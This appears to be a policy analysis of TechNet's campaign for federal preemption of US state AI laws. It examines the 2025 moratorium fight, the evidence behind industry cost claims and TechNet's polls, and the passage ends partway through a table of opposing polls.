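# TechNet's push for federal preemption of state AI laws

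## TechNet and its case for one national AI law

TechNet is an American trade association of technology companies that lobbies for a single federal law on artificial intelligence in place of state laws. The United States has no general AI statute. State legislatures have instead passed laws on deepfakes, chatbots, automated decisions and, since 2025, the safety of the most powerful models. TechNet has asked Congress since at least October 2024 to override these laws. It objects to what the industry calls a "patchwork" of state laws, with differing definitions and duties that one company must follow.

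TechNet says it represents over 100 companies, and together they employ more than 5 million people, according to its *Our Story*. They include Etsy, Nasdaq and the companies that build the leading AI models. Google and Amazon each had a senior executive on TechNet's Executive Council in June 2026, and TechNet's *Member Announcements* include OpenAI, Anthropic and Cohere. Axios also named Apple and Meta as members in July 2023, when TechNet launched "AI for America", a $25 million campaign to publicise AI's benefits.

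Linda Moore has run TechNet since 2014. She is a Democrat who was deputy political director in Bill Clinton's White House and later advised Senator Evan Bayh of Indiana. TechNet does much of its work far from Washington, and seven of its ten offices are in state capitals, from Sacramento to Tallahassee. In June 2026 it was fighting a data registration fee in New Jersey and a tax proposal in California. This work gives it direct experience of how laws differ between states. It also has its own interest in replacing those laws with a single national one, since lobbying one legislature is presumably cheaper than lobbying fifty.

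### What preemption means

Under the US Constitution, federal law prevails over state law where the two conflict, and Congress can explicitly bar states from legislating on a subject. Lawyers call both preemption. In the AI debate, the word usually means Congress overriding state laws with national standards, as Carnegie Endowment (2025) describes it.

How much state law is displaced depends on the kind of preemption. Congress could, for example, require AI developers to report serious accidents within 15 days. If that rule were a floor, it would displace weaker state rules, but a state could still require reports within three days. If it were a ceiling, no state could require more than Congress did. Hung (2026) discusses waivers and conditional preemption, which are compromises between the two that let states keep some authority on federal terms. Hung also discusses the presumption against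 preemption in fields that states have traditionally governed, which gives Congress reason to be explicit if it wants a ceiling.

Only a ceiling gives a company one rulebook, and TechNet's wording has to be read with that in mind.

### The letter of October 2024

On 31 October 2024 TechNet (2024) wrote to the four party leaders in Congress about the post-election session, asking for "full federal preemption". TechNet did not define the phrase, but it then called for "a single federal standard", which a federal minimum that states could exceed would not provide.

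TechNet was tracking 473 state AI bills by the end of October 2024, up from 69 in 2023, and it expected more the next year. It argues that a company operating across state lines must spend money on complying with each set of rules instead of on new products. It says small businesses suffer most because they lack the legal staff of their larger competitors. It also argues that nobody can plan or invest for the long term while the rules keep changing, and that the country therefore loses ground in the "global AI race".

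Each step in TechNet's argument depends on the one before it. The growing number of state bills matters only if bills become laws that bind companies, and those laws form a patchwork only if they differ. The differences must also be costly enough to hold back a company or a country.

TechNet did want some federal involvement in AI. The same letter urged Congress to write into statute the US AI Safety Institute, a body within the National Institute of Standards and Technology, the federal measurement agency. TechNet endorsed two bills with that aim, the Future of AI Innovation Act and the AI Advancement and Reliability Act. It wanted the institute to concentrate on "measurement science", or ways of assessing models, a role that would not oblige developers to do anything. TechNet also asked for consistent definitions and a clear division of responsibility among the companies that build and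 use AI, but it did not specify those responsibilities, so its plan for replacing state laws was vaguer than its call to remove them.

### From bills to binding rules

The numbers in the letter are for bills, most of which never become law. The Computer & Communications Industry Association, another trade group on TechNet's side, counted 1,134 state AI bills in 2025 in its *$600 Billion AI Abundance Dividend from Federal Preemption of State Laws* (2025), using data last updated in July. Of those, 131 became law, or fewer than one in eight. MultiState, a firm that tracks state legislation, gives full-year totals of 1,208 bills and 144 laws in its *2025 State of State AI Policy*.

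MultiState also sorted the 144 laws by what they do. Sixty-seven deal with deepfakes, mostly by punishing people who make or spread them. Another 27 contain no mandate, such as a Mississippi law that sets up a study group, and 22 bind only public bodies. The remaining 28 place specific mandates on private developers or deployers (companies that put an AI system to use). Most of the 28 are narrow, often confined to one profession or one use. The headline count is therefore about 43 times the number of laws that a technology company's lawyers would have to study.

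Other trackers use different criteria but reach similar results. Future of Privacy Forum's *The State of State AI 2025* (2025) found that around 9% of the bills it followed passed, most of them about government use of AI or state investment. The Forum's *From Proposal to Passage* lists just 27 laws, enacted in 14 states from 2023 to 2025, that directly or indirectly affect private developers and deployers.

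This weakens TechNet's first step but doesn't refute it. Laws accumulate, and a single broad statute in California can matter more than twenty narrow ones elsewhere. The pace has not slowed either. *As the state AI patchwork grows in 2026* (2026), from the startup advocacy group Engine, reports more than 1,500 bills in 45 states this year. Engine also observes that legislators have turned from broad frameworks to rules for particular products. Companion chatbots are the clearest case. Tech Policy Press' *Where State AI Legislation Stands Half Way Into 2026* (2026) counts 14 states that passed laws on them or something similar in 2026, six under Democratic control and eight under Republican. These laws could be seen as adding to the patchwork or as a sign of agreement among states, the two readings named in the title of *Patchwork or Consensus* (2026), an April memo from the Institute for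 Family Studies, a conservative think tank. Which description is right depends on how much the texts differ, which a count of laws doesn't measure.

### The evidence on small firms

TechNet's letter gave no figure for the cost of compliance and no source for the claim about small businesses. TechNet did cite a source in a June 2025 fact sheet defending the moratorium, a proposal then before Congress to stop states from enforcing AI laws for a fixed period. TechNet argued that small companies would gain most from the moratorium because compliance costs are "a huge burden" on them. The citation reads "cs.CY/Cornell University, January 2023".

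TechNet's citation gives no title or author. The letters "cs.CY" stand for "Computers and Society," a category on a preprint server that Cornell has long hosted, where researchers from anywhere can post papers. The paper that fits the month and the subject is *Compliance Costs of AI Technology Commercialization* by Wu and Liu (2023). Neither author wrote as a Cornell researcher. Weiyue Wu was the chief operating officer of PerceptIn, a self-driving vehicle startup, and Shaoshan Liu was its chief executive.

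Wu and Liu's main calculation is a simulation with invented accounts. A startup has revenue of $2 million and a "tech giant" has $20 million. Both pay a fixed compliance cost of $200,000 plus 5% of revenue. When Wu and Liu triple the fixed part to $600,000, the startup's operating margin falls from 13% to minus 7%, and the giant's from 22% to 20%. The arithmetic is sound, and a fixed cost surely does hurt a small firm more than a large one, but the size of the effect here depends on the numbers Wu and Liu chose.

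The rest of the paper describes PerceptIn's own experience in China, an unnamed European city and Japan. In the European city, the company budgeted 20 working days for answering the regulator and spent 400, at a cost of $200,000 instead of $10,000. In China it paid $25,000 a month for a test site because no testing standards existed. On average, compliance cost the company 2.3 times as much as research and development for each deployment. None of the cases involves a US state law, and in China and Japan the problem was the lack of an established process rather than too many laws. Wu and Liu do want uniform rules, but from a regulator modelled on the Food and Drug Administration, with the expertise to judge whether an AI product is ethical and legal. That is far more federal regulation than TechNet has asked for, and it doesn't support pausing state laws without replacing them.

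There is better evidence that small firms are worried. Crenshaw, writing for the US Chamber of Commerce, reports that 65% of small businesses are concerned about litigation and compliance costs from conflicting state and local AI laws. That figure doesn't show how much they spend. The one large sum Crenshaw gives is the projected cost to business of a single Californian privacy rule on algorithms, at over half a billion dollars. That cost would be just as high if no other state had such a rule.

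State laws on the most advanced AI models reserve their heaviest duties for developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue, a threshold that, as Fisher Phillips notes of California's version, spares smaller companies. Wu and Liu's hypothetical startup would have to grow 250-fold to reach it, and their hypothetical giant 25-fold. The small-firm argument therefore fails for these laws. It works better for rules on products. A startup that sells a companion chatbot in a dozen states may well face a dozen sets of obligations, as Engine puts it, and can't assume that its size will exempt it. TechNet's argument would be stronger if it distinguished between these two kinds of law.

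### How CCIA reached $600 billion

In November 2025, CCIA's chief economist, Trevor Wagener, estimated that preempting state AI laws would save the federal government about $600 billion through 2035. CCIA lobbies for companies such as Amazon, Apple, Meta and Google, as CFO Dive noted when it reported the estimate, so it is not a neutral party. The calculation is still worth examining, and it has two parts.

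The smaller part, $39 billion, comes from cheaper government contracting. The federal government spends about $1.3 trillion a decade on professional services such as consulting and accounting. CCIA's own research puts the productivity gain for workers who use AI at 15%. Wagener assumes that uniform rules would raise adoption by 20%, multiplies the two to get a gain of 3%, and applies that to the $1.3 trillion. Wagener offers no evidence for the 20%. The multiplication also works only if the 20% means that another fifth of all workers start using AI. If it means that the number of users grows by a fifth, and half of all workers use AI now, the gain is 1.5% and the saving halves.

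The other $561 billion is extra tax revenue, and this estimate has a larger problem. Wagener takes a forecast from the Penn Wharton Budget Model, a research group at the University of Pennsylvania, that AI will raise US output by 1.5% by 2035, or about $660 billion in that year. He phases in the gain year by year and counts 17.3% of it as federal revenue, because federal receipts have historically been that share of the economy. The total appears as revenue "from Federal Preemption". But the sentence CCIA quotes from the forecast is about the effect of AI and does not mention state law. Crediting the whole gain to preemption assumes that AI would add nothing to the US economy for ten years if the states kept their laws.

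Wagener writes that without preemption, adoption would "likely slow significantly", which would push "most" of the benefits beyond the ten-year window, but the sum in his table includes all of them. If preemption were responsible for a tenth of the gain, the tax figure would be $56 billion.

An earlier version shows how much the total depends on the inputs. In May 2025, CCIA's *A Federal Fiscal Case for Pre-Empting Discriminatory State AI Rules* (2025), by the same author, arrived at a total of up to $269 billion. It used a larger productivity gain for contractors and a smaller one for the economy, and it also credited preemption with the entire effect of AI. Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026) says that the $600 billion rests on CCIA's own assumptions rather than an independent estimate. The figure is arguably an estimate of what AI might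 be worth and hardly measures the cost of the patchwork.

TechNet's own claim about competition with other countries has even less support. The letter's only evidence is a figure of $826 billion for the "U.S. AI market" by 2030, but the footnote leads to a Statista page on the worldwide market. It is also not obvious that state laws favour foreign rivals. New York's safety law, for example, covers frontier models developed or operated in the state, so it would apply to a Chinese company that offered such a model to New Yorkers. An American developer would still bear costs that a rival with no American business avoids, and the size of those costs depends on what the laws require.

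### One developer, three state laws

The frontier safety laws of California, New York and Illinois are a good test of TechNet's case because they apply to the same few companies, several of them TechNet members. All three cover models trained with more than 10^26 computing operations and use a $500 million revenue threshold to define "large frontier developers", according to Skadden's *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (2026). The laws target catastrophic risks, which the Illinois General Assembly defined as risks of contributing to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people, or to over $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident.

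| | California (SB 53) | New York (RAISE Act) | Illinois (SB 315) |
|---|---|---|---|
| In effect | Already | 1 January 2027 | 1 January 2027 |
| Report of a critical safety incident | 15 days | 72 hours | 72 hours |
| Independent audit | None | None | Yearly, from 1 January 2028 |
| Whistleblower protections | Yes | No | Yes |

Suppose a large developer learns of a critical safety incident at 9 a.m. on Monday, 1 March 2027, and the reporting periods in New York, Illinois and California all start then. The developer must report to New York and Illinois by 9 a.m. on Thursday and to California by 16 March. If lives are in immediate danger, Illinois requires notice within 24 hours, according to Cooley's *Illinois SB 315 signals next phase of AI regulation* (2026), and so does California. A company that meets the shortest deadline in each situation will be on time in all three states.

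The audit is no harder to reconcile, because only Illinois requires one and passing it breaks no rule elsewhere. It does add to a developer's obligations, though. The auditor and the developer may have no financial interest in each other, and the developer must publish a summary within 30 days of receiving the report, according to Crowell &amp; Moring's *Illinois Imposes Transparency and Safety Obligations on Frontier AI Systems*.

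Some duties do not nest in this way. Before a large developer develops, deploys or operates a frontier model in New York, it must file a disclosure statement with the state's Department of Financial Services and pay a share of the department's costs, as Cybersecurity Law Report describes. Complying with Illinois law does not satisfy these requirements. Incident reports go to the same department in New York, but to the emergency management agency and the attorney general in Illinois, so developers must file separately even when the reports are identical. The New York office can also make its own rules, according to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026), and these may widen the differences between the laws. Davis Polk's *New York joins California regulating development frontier AI models* notes that the office may instead accept federal standards for incident reporting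 in place of the state's, which could bring the laws closer together.

A company that meets the strictest rule therefore satisfies most of the substance of the three laws, and the remaining state paperwork looks modest for a company with half a billion dollars in revenue. Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) describes the Illinois law as built on the same template as the other two, with several notable differences, the most significant being the audit. The similarity is deliberate. Future of Privacy Forum's *California’s SB 53* recounts that California's governor, Gavin Newsom, offered SB 53 as a blueprint for other states when he signed it. New York then replaced much of its own text with California's.

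TechNet could fairly answer that lawyers must still read all three laws, which takes real work. Skadden's client alert of July 2026 describes New York's law as applying only to models with more than $100 million in computing costs. MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations (RAISE Act)* (2026) had already reported that the final version follows California's definition of a covered model, and it attributes the $100 million test to the original bill. If a leading law firm and a specialist tracker disagree about whom a statute covers, the uncertainty is a burden even where the duties match. But it is a different burden from the one in the letter, and three states copying from one another is far from fifty states each writing different rules.

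### Who should move first

Defenders of the state laws reply that states are legislating because Congress has not. In remarks relayed by PYMNTS (2025), an analyst of state legislation told reporters that there are so many proposals "because of that lack of AI policy at the federal level". States took up data privacy for the same reason. Brookings' *What is California’s AI safety law* describes California as filling a gap while the federal debate stalled.

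TechNet does not really dispute this. Its 2024 letter began the case for preemption by saying that AI had "outpaced federal regulatory frameworks" and that this had caused the fragmentation. The disagreement is over whether to pause state AI laws before Congress passes a national one. Moore argued in June 2025 that a pause would give Congress time to write a national framework, and TechNet added that states could still enforce their ordinary laws on consumer protection, privacy and discrimination in the meantime. The argument has some merit, since every state statute that takes effect makes a single standard harder to agree on. But a pause would not oblige Congress to use the time, and by removing the industry's reason to want a federal law, it would also remove much of the pressure to pass one.

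If the order is reversed and a federal standard comes first, the distinction between floor and ceiling matters again. The sponsors of the FRONTIER Act, a House bill on the largest models, are now rewriting it as a floor, and Broadband Breakfast asks whether that would leave the industry with the same patchwork it has today. For the three laws above, it mostly would. If Congress adopted California's 15-day deadline as a floor, New York could keep its 72-hour deadline and Illinois could keep its auditors.

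## The 2025 moratorium and the 99–1 vote

In 2025 Congress came close to pausing state AI laws with no national law to replace them. TechNet had proposed a narrower moratorium in March, when the Trump administration invited comments on its planned AI Action Plan. It would have applied to state laws about "the development of frontier AI models" and lasted "until national standards are adopted", according to Axios' *How tech is weighing in on Trump 2.0's AI stance* (2025). State laws on hiring software or companion chatbots would have stayed in force. The bill that reached the House floor two months later would have paused those laws too, for ten years, whether or not national standards were adopted.

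### The House text

The moratorium was part of H.R. 1, the tax and spending package that President Trump called the One Big Beautiful Bill. The House Energy and Commerce Committee advanced it 29–24 on 14 May, after Democrats tried to remove the moratorium, according to IAPP, an association of privacy professionals. The full House passed the package 215–214 on 22 May, as Sullivan noted in *A Federal AI Power Move... without a Real Preemption Clause* (2025).

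Transparency Coalition's *Guide to Congress’ proposed 10-year moratorium on state AI laws* (2025) contains the full wording of section 43201(c). The section would have barred state and local governments for ten years from enforcing any law "limiting, restricting, or otherwise regulating" AI models, AI systems or automated decision systems. The last category was very broad, covering any process derived from machine learning, statistical modelling or data analytics that issues a score, classification or recommendation to "materially influence or replace human decision making".

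Software that recommends rents to landlords fits that definition. Colorado, San Francisco, Philadelphia and Minneapolis had all restricted it, according to *Ranking Member Cantwell Says Blackburn-Cruz AI Moratorium Amendment Does Nothing to Protect*, a briefing from Senator Maria Cantwell, the senior Democrat on the Senate Commerce Committee. Cantwell also argued that the moratorium would reach robocall laws, including one that Arkansas passed in 1981. That seems doubtful, because a machine can dial numbers without analysing any data.

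The House text exempted state laws that made AI easier to deploy, generally applicable laws that treated AI like other systems with comparable functions, and any provision whose violation carried a criminal penalty. But the first two exemptions were in a single list joined by "and", so on a literal reading, a generally applicable law was exempt only if its main purpose was also to promote AI. A court might well have avoided that result by holding that an ordinary fraud statute doesn't regulate AI.

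A bill from Cantwell's briefing shows how the exceptions worked. Minnesota was considering barring companion chatbot platforms from letting minors use them for "recreational purposes". Because such a law applies only to AI systems and regulates rather than promotes them, the House text would have let Minnesota pass it but not enforce it, unless the legislature made violations a crime.

### The Byrd Rule and the broadband money

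Most bills need 60 votes to overcome a filibuster in the Senate, where Republicans held 53 seats. Budget reconciliation lets a simple majority pass budget measures, but the Byrd Rule keeps out provisions that have no effect on the budget or only an incidental one. Any senator may object to a provision on this ground, and the parliamentarian, who advises the Senate on procedure, then gives an opinion. A provision that breaks the rule needs 60 votes to stay in.

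The House version looked vulnerable in the Senate because its ban on state laws applied regardless of how the Commerce Department spent the $500 million the bill gave it to modernise its computer systems. The committee's chair, Brett Guthrie, defended the moratorium as protection for that investment. Tabin (2025), in *Testimony on Behalf of the National Conference of State Legislatures*, told Vermont lawmakers that the Senate could find the measure ineligible because it was regulatory rather than fiscal.

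Ted Cruz, the Texas Republican who chairs the Senate Commerce Committee, responded to this problem on 5 June by making the moratorium a condition of federal money. His text, printed in Transparency Coalition's *New version of 10-year state AI law ban tied to broadband funding* (2025), added $500 million to the Broadband Equity, Access, and Deployment program (BEAD), which pays for internet connections in underserved areas. States that enforced their AI laws could not receive BEAD money. Because the condition applied to the whole program, it also threatened about $42 billion that Congress had provided earlier.

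The parliamentarian accepted this version on 21 June, surprising lobbyists on the other side, but reopened the question five days later. Cruz then narrowed the text. *Inside Tech's Risky Gamble to Kill State AI Regulations for a Decade*, in the newsletter Obsolete, explains that states would now risk their share of the older fund only if they took some of the new $500 million. Cruz's committee called the new program "optional". Cantwell replied that Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick could still force states into it through his power to approve their broadband plans.

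If Cruz was right that states could decline the funding, the moratorium would have done much less for TechNet's cause. Split equally among fifty states, $500 million comes to $10 million each, which California or New York could easily turn down. Poorer and more rural states had more reason to accept. Obsolete calculates that Montana's total BEAD allotment equals 22% of its state budget, while New York's equals 0.3%. The states most willing to regulate AI were therefore the most likely to decline, and companies would still have faced much of the patchwork of state laws that the moratorium was meant to suspend.

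Cruz's text also dropped the House exception for criminal penalties. Minnesota could have kept its chatbot law by refusing the money, but if it took the money, making violations a crime would no longer have exempted the law from the moratorium.

### What TechNet claimed about the pause

In TechNet's June fact sheet, which cited that month's bill text, Moore described the measure as a pause on "state-level AI model development laws". This was roughly what TechNet had requested in March, but Cruz had kept the House's three categories. The moratorium covered California's law requiring developers to disclose their training data, which does concern development. It also covered Utah's law requiring some businesses to tell customers that they are dealing with an AI, and the part of Colorado's AI Act that governs companies using high-risk systems, neither of which concerns development. Public Citizen,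 a consumer group that opposed the moratorium, counted at least 200 laws that it would have blocked, including rules for self-driving vehicles, according to Bloomberg Law's *State Policymakers On Guard Against Future Federal AI Preemption* (2025).

TechNet also promised that states could still enforce "applicable consumer protection laws", including those on child safety, but the bill exempted only *generally* applicable laws. A state could have kept prosecuting people for child sexual abuse material under a law that covers every way of making it. The exemption did not cover Minnesota's chatbot ban, which singles out AI. *Conservatives, Little Tech, and Business Leaders Voice Support*, from Cruz's Senate Commerce Committee, was more careful and said only that "tech-neutral" child-safety and privacy laws would survive. TechNet's claim was true only of generally applicable laws, but the dispute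 was over laws written specifically for AI.

TechNet is not listed among the signers of the U.S. Chamber of Commerce's (2025) letter of 9 June supporting the moratorium, or among the supporters whom Cruz's committee quoted. That probably means little, since most of the letter's signers were state and local chambers of commerce. TechNet's members could also lobby through other groups. INCOMPAS, a trade association whose members include Amazon, Google and Meta, lobbied for the ten-year ban, according to PYMNTS's *Tech Giants Seek 10-Year Freeze on State AI Rules*, citing the Financial Times.

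Dario Amodei, chief executive of TechNet member Anthropic, opposed the moratorium. Amodei wrote in the New York Times in June that a ten-year moratorium was "far too blunt an instrument" for a technology moving so fast, as reported in The Hill's *Anthropic CEO*. Amodei argued that a moratorium without a federal plan would leave the country with neither state action nor a national policy. Amodei wanted Congress to make AI developers disclose how they test their models and reduce risks, and accepted that such a standard could then supersede state laws. This is close to TechNet's position of October 2024, but the two differ on whether federal rules should come before preemption.

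### Who opposed it, and why

The opposition included many Republicans who supported the rest of the bill. Seventeen Republican governors (2025), including Bill Lee of Tennessee, asked congressional leaders on 27 June to remove the moratorium. They endorsed Trump's goal of American dominance in AI, but objected that their own protections would have to wait for "as-yet-unwritten regulations" from Congress. They cited Arkansas's ban on sexually explicit AI images of real people and Utah's disclosure law as examples of these protections. They complained that Congress was burying the provision in a large bill without a proper public debate.

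Earlier in the month, 260 state legislators had written to Congress with much the same request. They came from all fifty states and included 130 Republicans, 129 Democrats and one independent, according to Public Citizen's *Congress Should Heed State Lawmakers’ Request to Oppose AI Preemption*. Forty state attorneys general from both parties warned that they would lose laws against deceptive deepfakes, AI-generated explicit material and automated phone scams. Parents whose children had died after online harms also wrote to lawmakers. One was Megan Garcia of Florida, who has sued the maker of a chatbot that she says pushed her 14-year-old son to kill himself.

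These groups all opposed the moratorium but did not necessarily agree on what should follow. Tabin's organisation, which represents the state legislatures, wanted a federal minimum that states could exceed, so it would also have rejected TechNet's single standard. Support for the moratorium also crossed party lines. A year after signing his state's AI Act, Colorado's Democratic governor, Jared Polis, backed the moratorium through a spokesman as a way to give Congress time.

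### The Cruz–Blackburn deal

Senator Marsha Blackburn of Tennessee was one of the first Senate Republicans to object. Her state's music industry had championed the ELVIS Act, which restricts the use of AI to copy an artist's voice without consent, and she had long worked on children's online safety. Axios (2025) reported that in late June she privately proposed a two-year moratorium that would exempt existing state AI laws as well as rules on children's online safety. On 29 June she and Cruz agreed on a five-year moratorium with a weaker exemption.

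Under the deal, states could enforce "generally applicable" laws, including those on child online safety, child sexual abuse material and the protection of a person's voice or likeness, but only if the laws addressed AI "without undue or disproportionate burden". Arnold and Bullock (2025), in *The AI Moratorium*, a commentary for the Institute for Law & AI, concluded that this condition probably applied to every item on the list, because a comma separates it from the last item, the common law, and because it would make little sense to apply it only to the common law, which is general by nature. They thought the ELVIS Act would probably fail the test because almost all of its burden falls on AI companies.

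Supporters read the clause differently. R Street Institute's *The Blackburn-Cruz AI Regulatory Pause Compromise Offers a Path Forward* holds that the deal simply named some types of generally applicable law that would be exempt. This reading fits Blackburn's aim, but it would leave the condition with very little effect.

Under the deal, a company could have argued that Minnesota's chatbot ban was not generally applicable because it covered only chatbots, even if it concerned child safety. If a court disagreed, the company could have argued that keeping minors off its platform was a disproportionate burden on AI. Minnesota might have won both arguments, but Arnold and Bullock expected that companies could sue to block enforcement, so the state would have had to defend its law in court first.

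TechNet applauded the agreement, and Moore again described it as a pause on "AI model development legislation". But the deal is hard to reconcile with TechNet's fact sheet, because Blackburn would hardly have needed to bargain for an exemption if nothing in the earlier text had threatened child-safety laws.

### Why the deal collapsed

The deal lasted less than a day. On Monday 30 June, a coalition of over 130 organizations (2025), led by groups such as Common Sense Media and Encode AI, told senators that recent child-safety laws "burden AI systems by design" and so fell outside the exemption. The coalition also said states would have to prove their laws passed the test, although the clause doesn't say who bears the burden of proof. Blackburn also faced pressure from the right. Steve Bannon, the former Trump adviser, said he had called her about striking the provision, and the conservative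 lawyer Mike Davis campaigned against it (Perrigo and Chow, *Senators Reject 10-Year Ban on State-Level AI Regulation*, 2025).

Blackburn withdrew that evening and joined Cantwell in an amendment to delete the whole AI section. In a statement published in *US Senate Drops Proposed Moratorium on State AI Laws in Budget Vote* (Hendrix, 2025), she said the new language was unacceptable to the people who most needed protection. Cruz blamed "outside interests", including China, California's governor and a teachers' union leader. *Senate pulls AI regulatory ban from GOP bill after complaints from states* (Brown and O'Brien, 2025) notes that he did not mention the Republican governors.

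### How to read 99–1

The Senate began voting at 4:09 a.m. on 1 July, five minutes after Cruz rose to speak about AI, according to the Senate Press Gallery's log, *Tuesday, July 1, 2025* (2025). By then Cruz had dropped the compromise and was urging colleagues to remove the moratorium, and he voted to strike it himself. Thom Tillis of North Carolina cast the only vote against striking it, and a person familiar with the matter told Perrigo and Chow that his vote may have been a mistake.

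The margin is therefore a poor measure of how many senators opposed the moratorium. Democrats and the independents who caucused with them held 47 seats, so they needed four Republicans for a majority to strike it. Blackburn, Josh Hawley and Rand Paul had publicly opposed the provision, and Susan Collins co-sponsored the amendment. If all 47 were also in favor of striking it, there were 51 votes. The other 48 came from Republicans, some of whom had doubts of their own, but by then a supporter like Cruz had nothing to gain by voting no.

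By the same count, if Blackburn had kept to the deal, the vote to strike would have been 50–50, and the amendment would have failed because a tie defeats it. Cruz said the compromise could have "passed easily" with her support. It would still have had to return to the House, which had passed the original by one vote. Marjorie Taylor Greene, a Georgia Republican in the House, had promised to oppose any version containing the moratorium.

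The 99–1 vote was not a vote against preemption in general. Blackburn said Congress could not block state laws "until" it had passed "federally preemptive legislation" on children's safety and online privacy, which leaves room for overriding the states once federal protections exist. Cantwell also said removing the moratorium gave the Senate time to write a national framework. Jay Obernolte, a California Republican and one of the moratorium's main backers in the House, had made a similar point in February, before the bill existed, when he said "We can't preempt something with nothing".

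## What TechNet's polls asked and found

Less than two weeks after the House passed the moratorium, the polling firm Morning Consult surveyed 2,065 registered voters online about AI laws for TechNet, on 3 and 4 June 2025. TechNet's *National AI Attitudes Survey* (2025) gives the questions and results. TechNet repeated most of the questions with 1,978 voters on 22–24 November, when Republican leaders were considering preemption again, and published the results in its *National Tracking Poll* (2025). Both polls have a stated margin of error of two percentage points, which accounts for random sampling error but not for the effect of question wording.

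### One policy or fifty

On the main question, voters could choose only "a single national development policy around artificial intelligence" or "50 individual states mandating their own development policies", even if neither was exactly right. In both polls, 71% chose the single policy and 29% chose the states. Morning Consult asked the question again towards the end of each survey, and support for the single policy rose to 76% in June and 75% in November. TechNet publicised the higher figures.

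In June, voters answered nine questions in between, most of which presented TechNet's side of the argument. Morning Consult told voters that states had considered over 1,000 AI bills that year, then asked whether "this fragmented system of AI laws" would make it harder to beat China. This wording treated the bills as laws, although fewer than one in eight of that year's bills would pass. Another question spent two sentences on the argument that conflicting laws harm startups and one on the view that federal regulation is too slow.

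Neither poll described any state law, although TechNet's summary presents the 76% as what voters thought "after learning about AI development laws". Voters learned how many bills there were and what might go wrong, but not what the bills would do.

Even so, these questions changed few minds. A net 88 voters shifted towards the single policy in June, when each voter answered nine questions in between, and a net 82 did in November, when each answered twelve. The 71% is the fairer figure, though it isn't quite neutral either, because voters had just answered questions about China winning the AI race and the importance of a national standard.

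The November poll also tested two wordings of one question. Morning Consult asked about half the sample whether "individual states" should be unable to control AI development for the rest of the country, and 64% agreed. For the other half, it changed the wording to "large states like California or Texas", and 60% agreed.

The lack of a "don't know" option probably mattered more than the order of the questions. Between 14% and 23% of voters chose that option on the June AI policy questions that offered it. If 20% had done so on the main question, drawn proportionally from both sides, the first result would have been 57% for the single policy, 23% for the states and 20% undecided. If all the undecided voters had come from the single policy's side, it would still have led by 51% to 29%. A "don't know" option would therefore have reduced TechNet's majority but probably not eliminated it.

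The polls also didn't offer the option of a federal floor, a minimum standard that states could exceed, which some voters may have wanted. In both polls, 70% agreed that national standards would be crucial for compliance and "can still allow states to address concerns related to their own residents". Agreement is hard to interpret because the statement combines two claims, but it doesn't suggest that voters wanted states to stop making rules altogether.

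### Using the 76% to support a moratorium

The main question assumed that there would be a national policy, but the moratorium would have suspended state laws without creating one. TechNet didn't ask whether voters who preferred a single national policy might still have preferred separate state laws to having no policy at all.

Moore (2025) nevertheless cited the 76% in an op-ed supporting the moratorium. She described the moratorium as applying to "new state-level laws", although it also covered existing ones. She also wrote that a national framework should leave states room to deal with "high-risk, consumer-facing uses of AI" where regulation had gaps. The moratorium, which covered laws on companion chatbots, would have left them little room to do so.

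The 76% is even less relevant because the question used the word "development." Someone could want a single national policy on how companies build AI models and still want their own state to regulate how employers or landlords use them, and the moratorium covered both development and use.

### Where the summaries depart from the questions

Both TechNet's June summary and the press release, TechNet (2025), state that 69% of voters think a patchwork of state laws "would entrench big AI developers". In Moore's op-ed, the same 69% believe that state-by-state regulation would "cement the power of big players". The poll question was whether keeping up with 50 changing sets of state laws "would make it harder for smaller companies to develop AI technology", and it didn't mention big companies. A burden on small firms may well help large ones, but TechNet inferred that from the voters' answers. Separately,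 68% agreed that a national standard was important so that startups could compete with bigger companies, which is closer to TechNet's claim but doesn't establish that voters think state laws entrench big developers.

TechNet also reported that 69% of voters agreed that states and localities "do not have" the expertise to spot security vulnerabilities their own AI laws could create. Voters saw a weaker statement, which was that these authorities "may not have the knowledge and capacity" to identify vulnerabilities and should not set national security standards for AI. It did not suggest that state laws might cause the vulnerabilities. Someone who thinks the federal government should handle defence could easily agree with it and still want their state to regulate chatbots. Moore went further than TechNet's summary, writing that nearly seven in ten voters think states lack the expertise "to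 regulate AI effectively".

The November summary restored "may not" but dropped "national", which made it appear that 68% of voters opposed states setting "security standards" of any kind.

The November poll also asked who should decide between a single national policy and separate state ones. Congress got 49%, the President 17% and "someone else" 14%, while 21% had no opinion. States were not among the answers, and Congress got slightly less than half, but TechNet (2025), the press release for the poll, said in its headline that Americans "overwhelmingly" preferred Congress to "individual states". Respondents did clearly prefer Congress to the President, which was awkward for supporters of the executive order on state AI laws that Trump signed the following month.

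### Polls from opponents of preemption

Opponents of preemption also commissioned polls, some with wording just as slanted. Common Sense Media, which campaigned against the moratorium, surveyed 1,022 voters with Echelon Insights in May 2025. According to its *New Poll Reveals Strong Bipartisan Opposition to Proposed Ban* (2025), 81% agreed that "we shouldn't force states to sit on the sidelines for a full decade". A more useful result is that 59% opposed using the budget bill to stop states from regulating AI for ten years, with Republicans opposed by 50% to 31%. The poll also found that 73% wanted both the states and the federal government to regulate AI, an answer that TechNet's main question did not allow.

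The Institute for Family Studies' *Americans Oppose the AI Regulation Moratorium by a 3-to-1 Margin* (2025) has the plainest wording. In June 2025, the institute and YouGov asked 763 people who had voted in 2024 whether they supported legislation to "block states from regulating AI for ten years". Opponents outnumbered supporters by three to one. In November, the institute asked about adding a similar block to a military spending bill, and 57% opposed it while 19% supported it, according to its *Americans Reject AI Preemption in NDAA 3-to-1*. The ratio was the same as in June, when the question didn't mention any particular bill, though some voters in November may have objected to the use of a military bill.

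Three other groups offered voters a choice between allowing state AI laws and forbidding them. Demand Progress' *National AI Toplines* (2025) reports a poll of 2,257 likely voters, which the progressive advocacy group began on the day TechNet's second poll ended. Tech Oversight Project's *National Tracking Poll* (2026) reports a survey of 1,800 registered voters on 17–19 December. The group, a critic of the large technology companies, used TechNet's pollster, Morning Consult. AI Policy Institute's *Generic Toplines* (2026) reports a January 2026 poll of 2,830 likely voters. The institute, an advocacy group concerned with the risks of advanced AI, drew its sample from competitive House districts rather than the whole country, as the title of its *Battleground Voters Want AI Guardrails* (2026) suggests.

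| Poll | Situation in the question | Allow state laws | Forbid them | Not sure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Demand Progress | A bill in Congress would prevent state AI laws | 52% | 35% | 12% |
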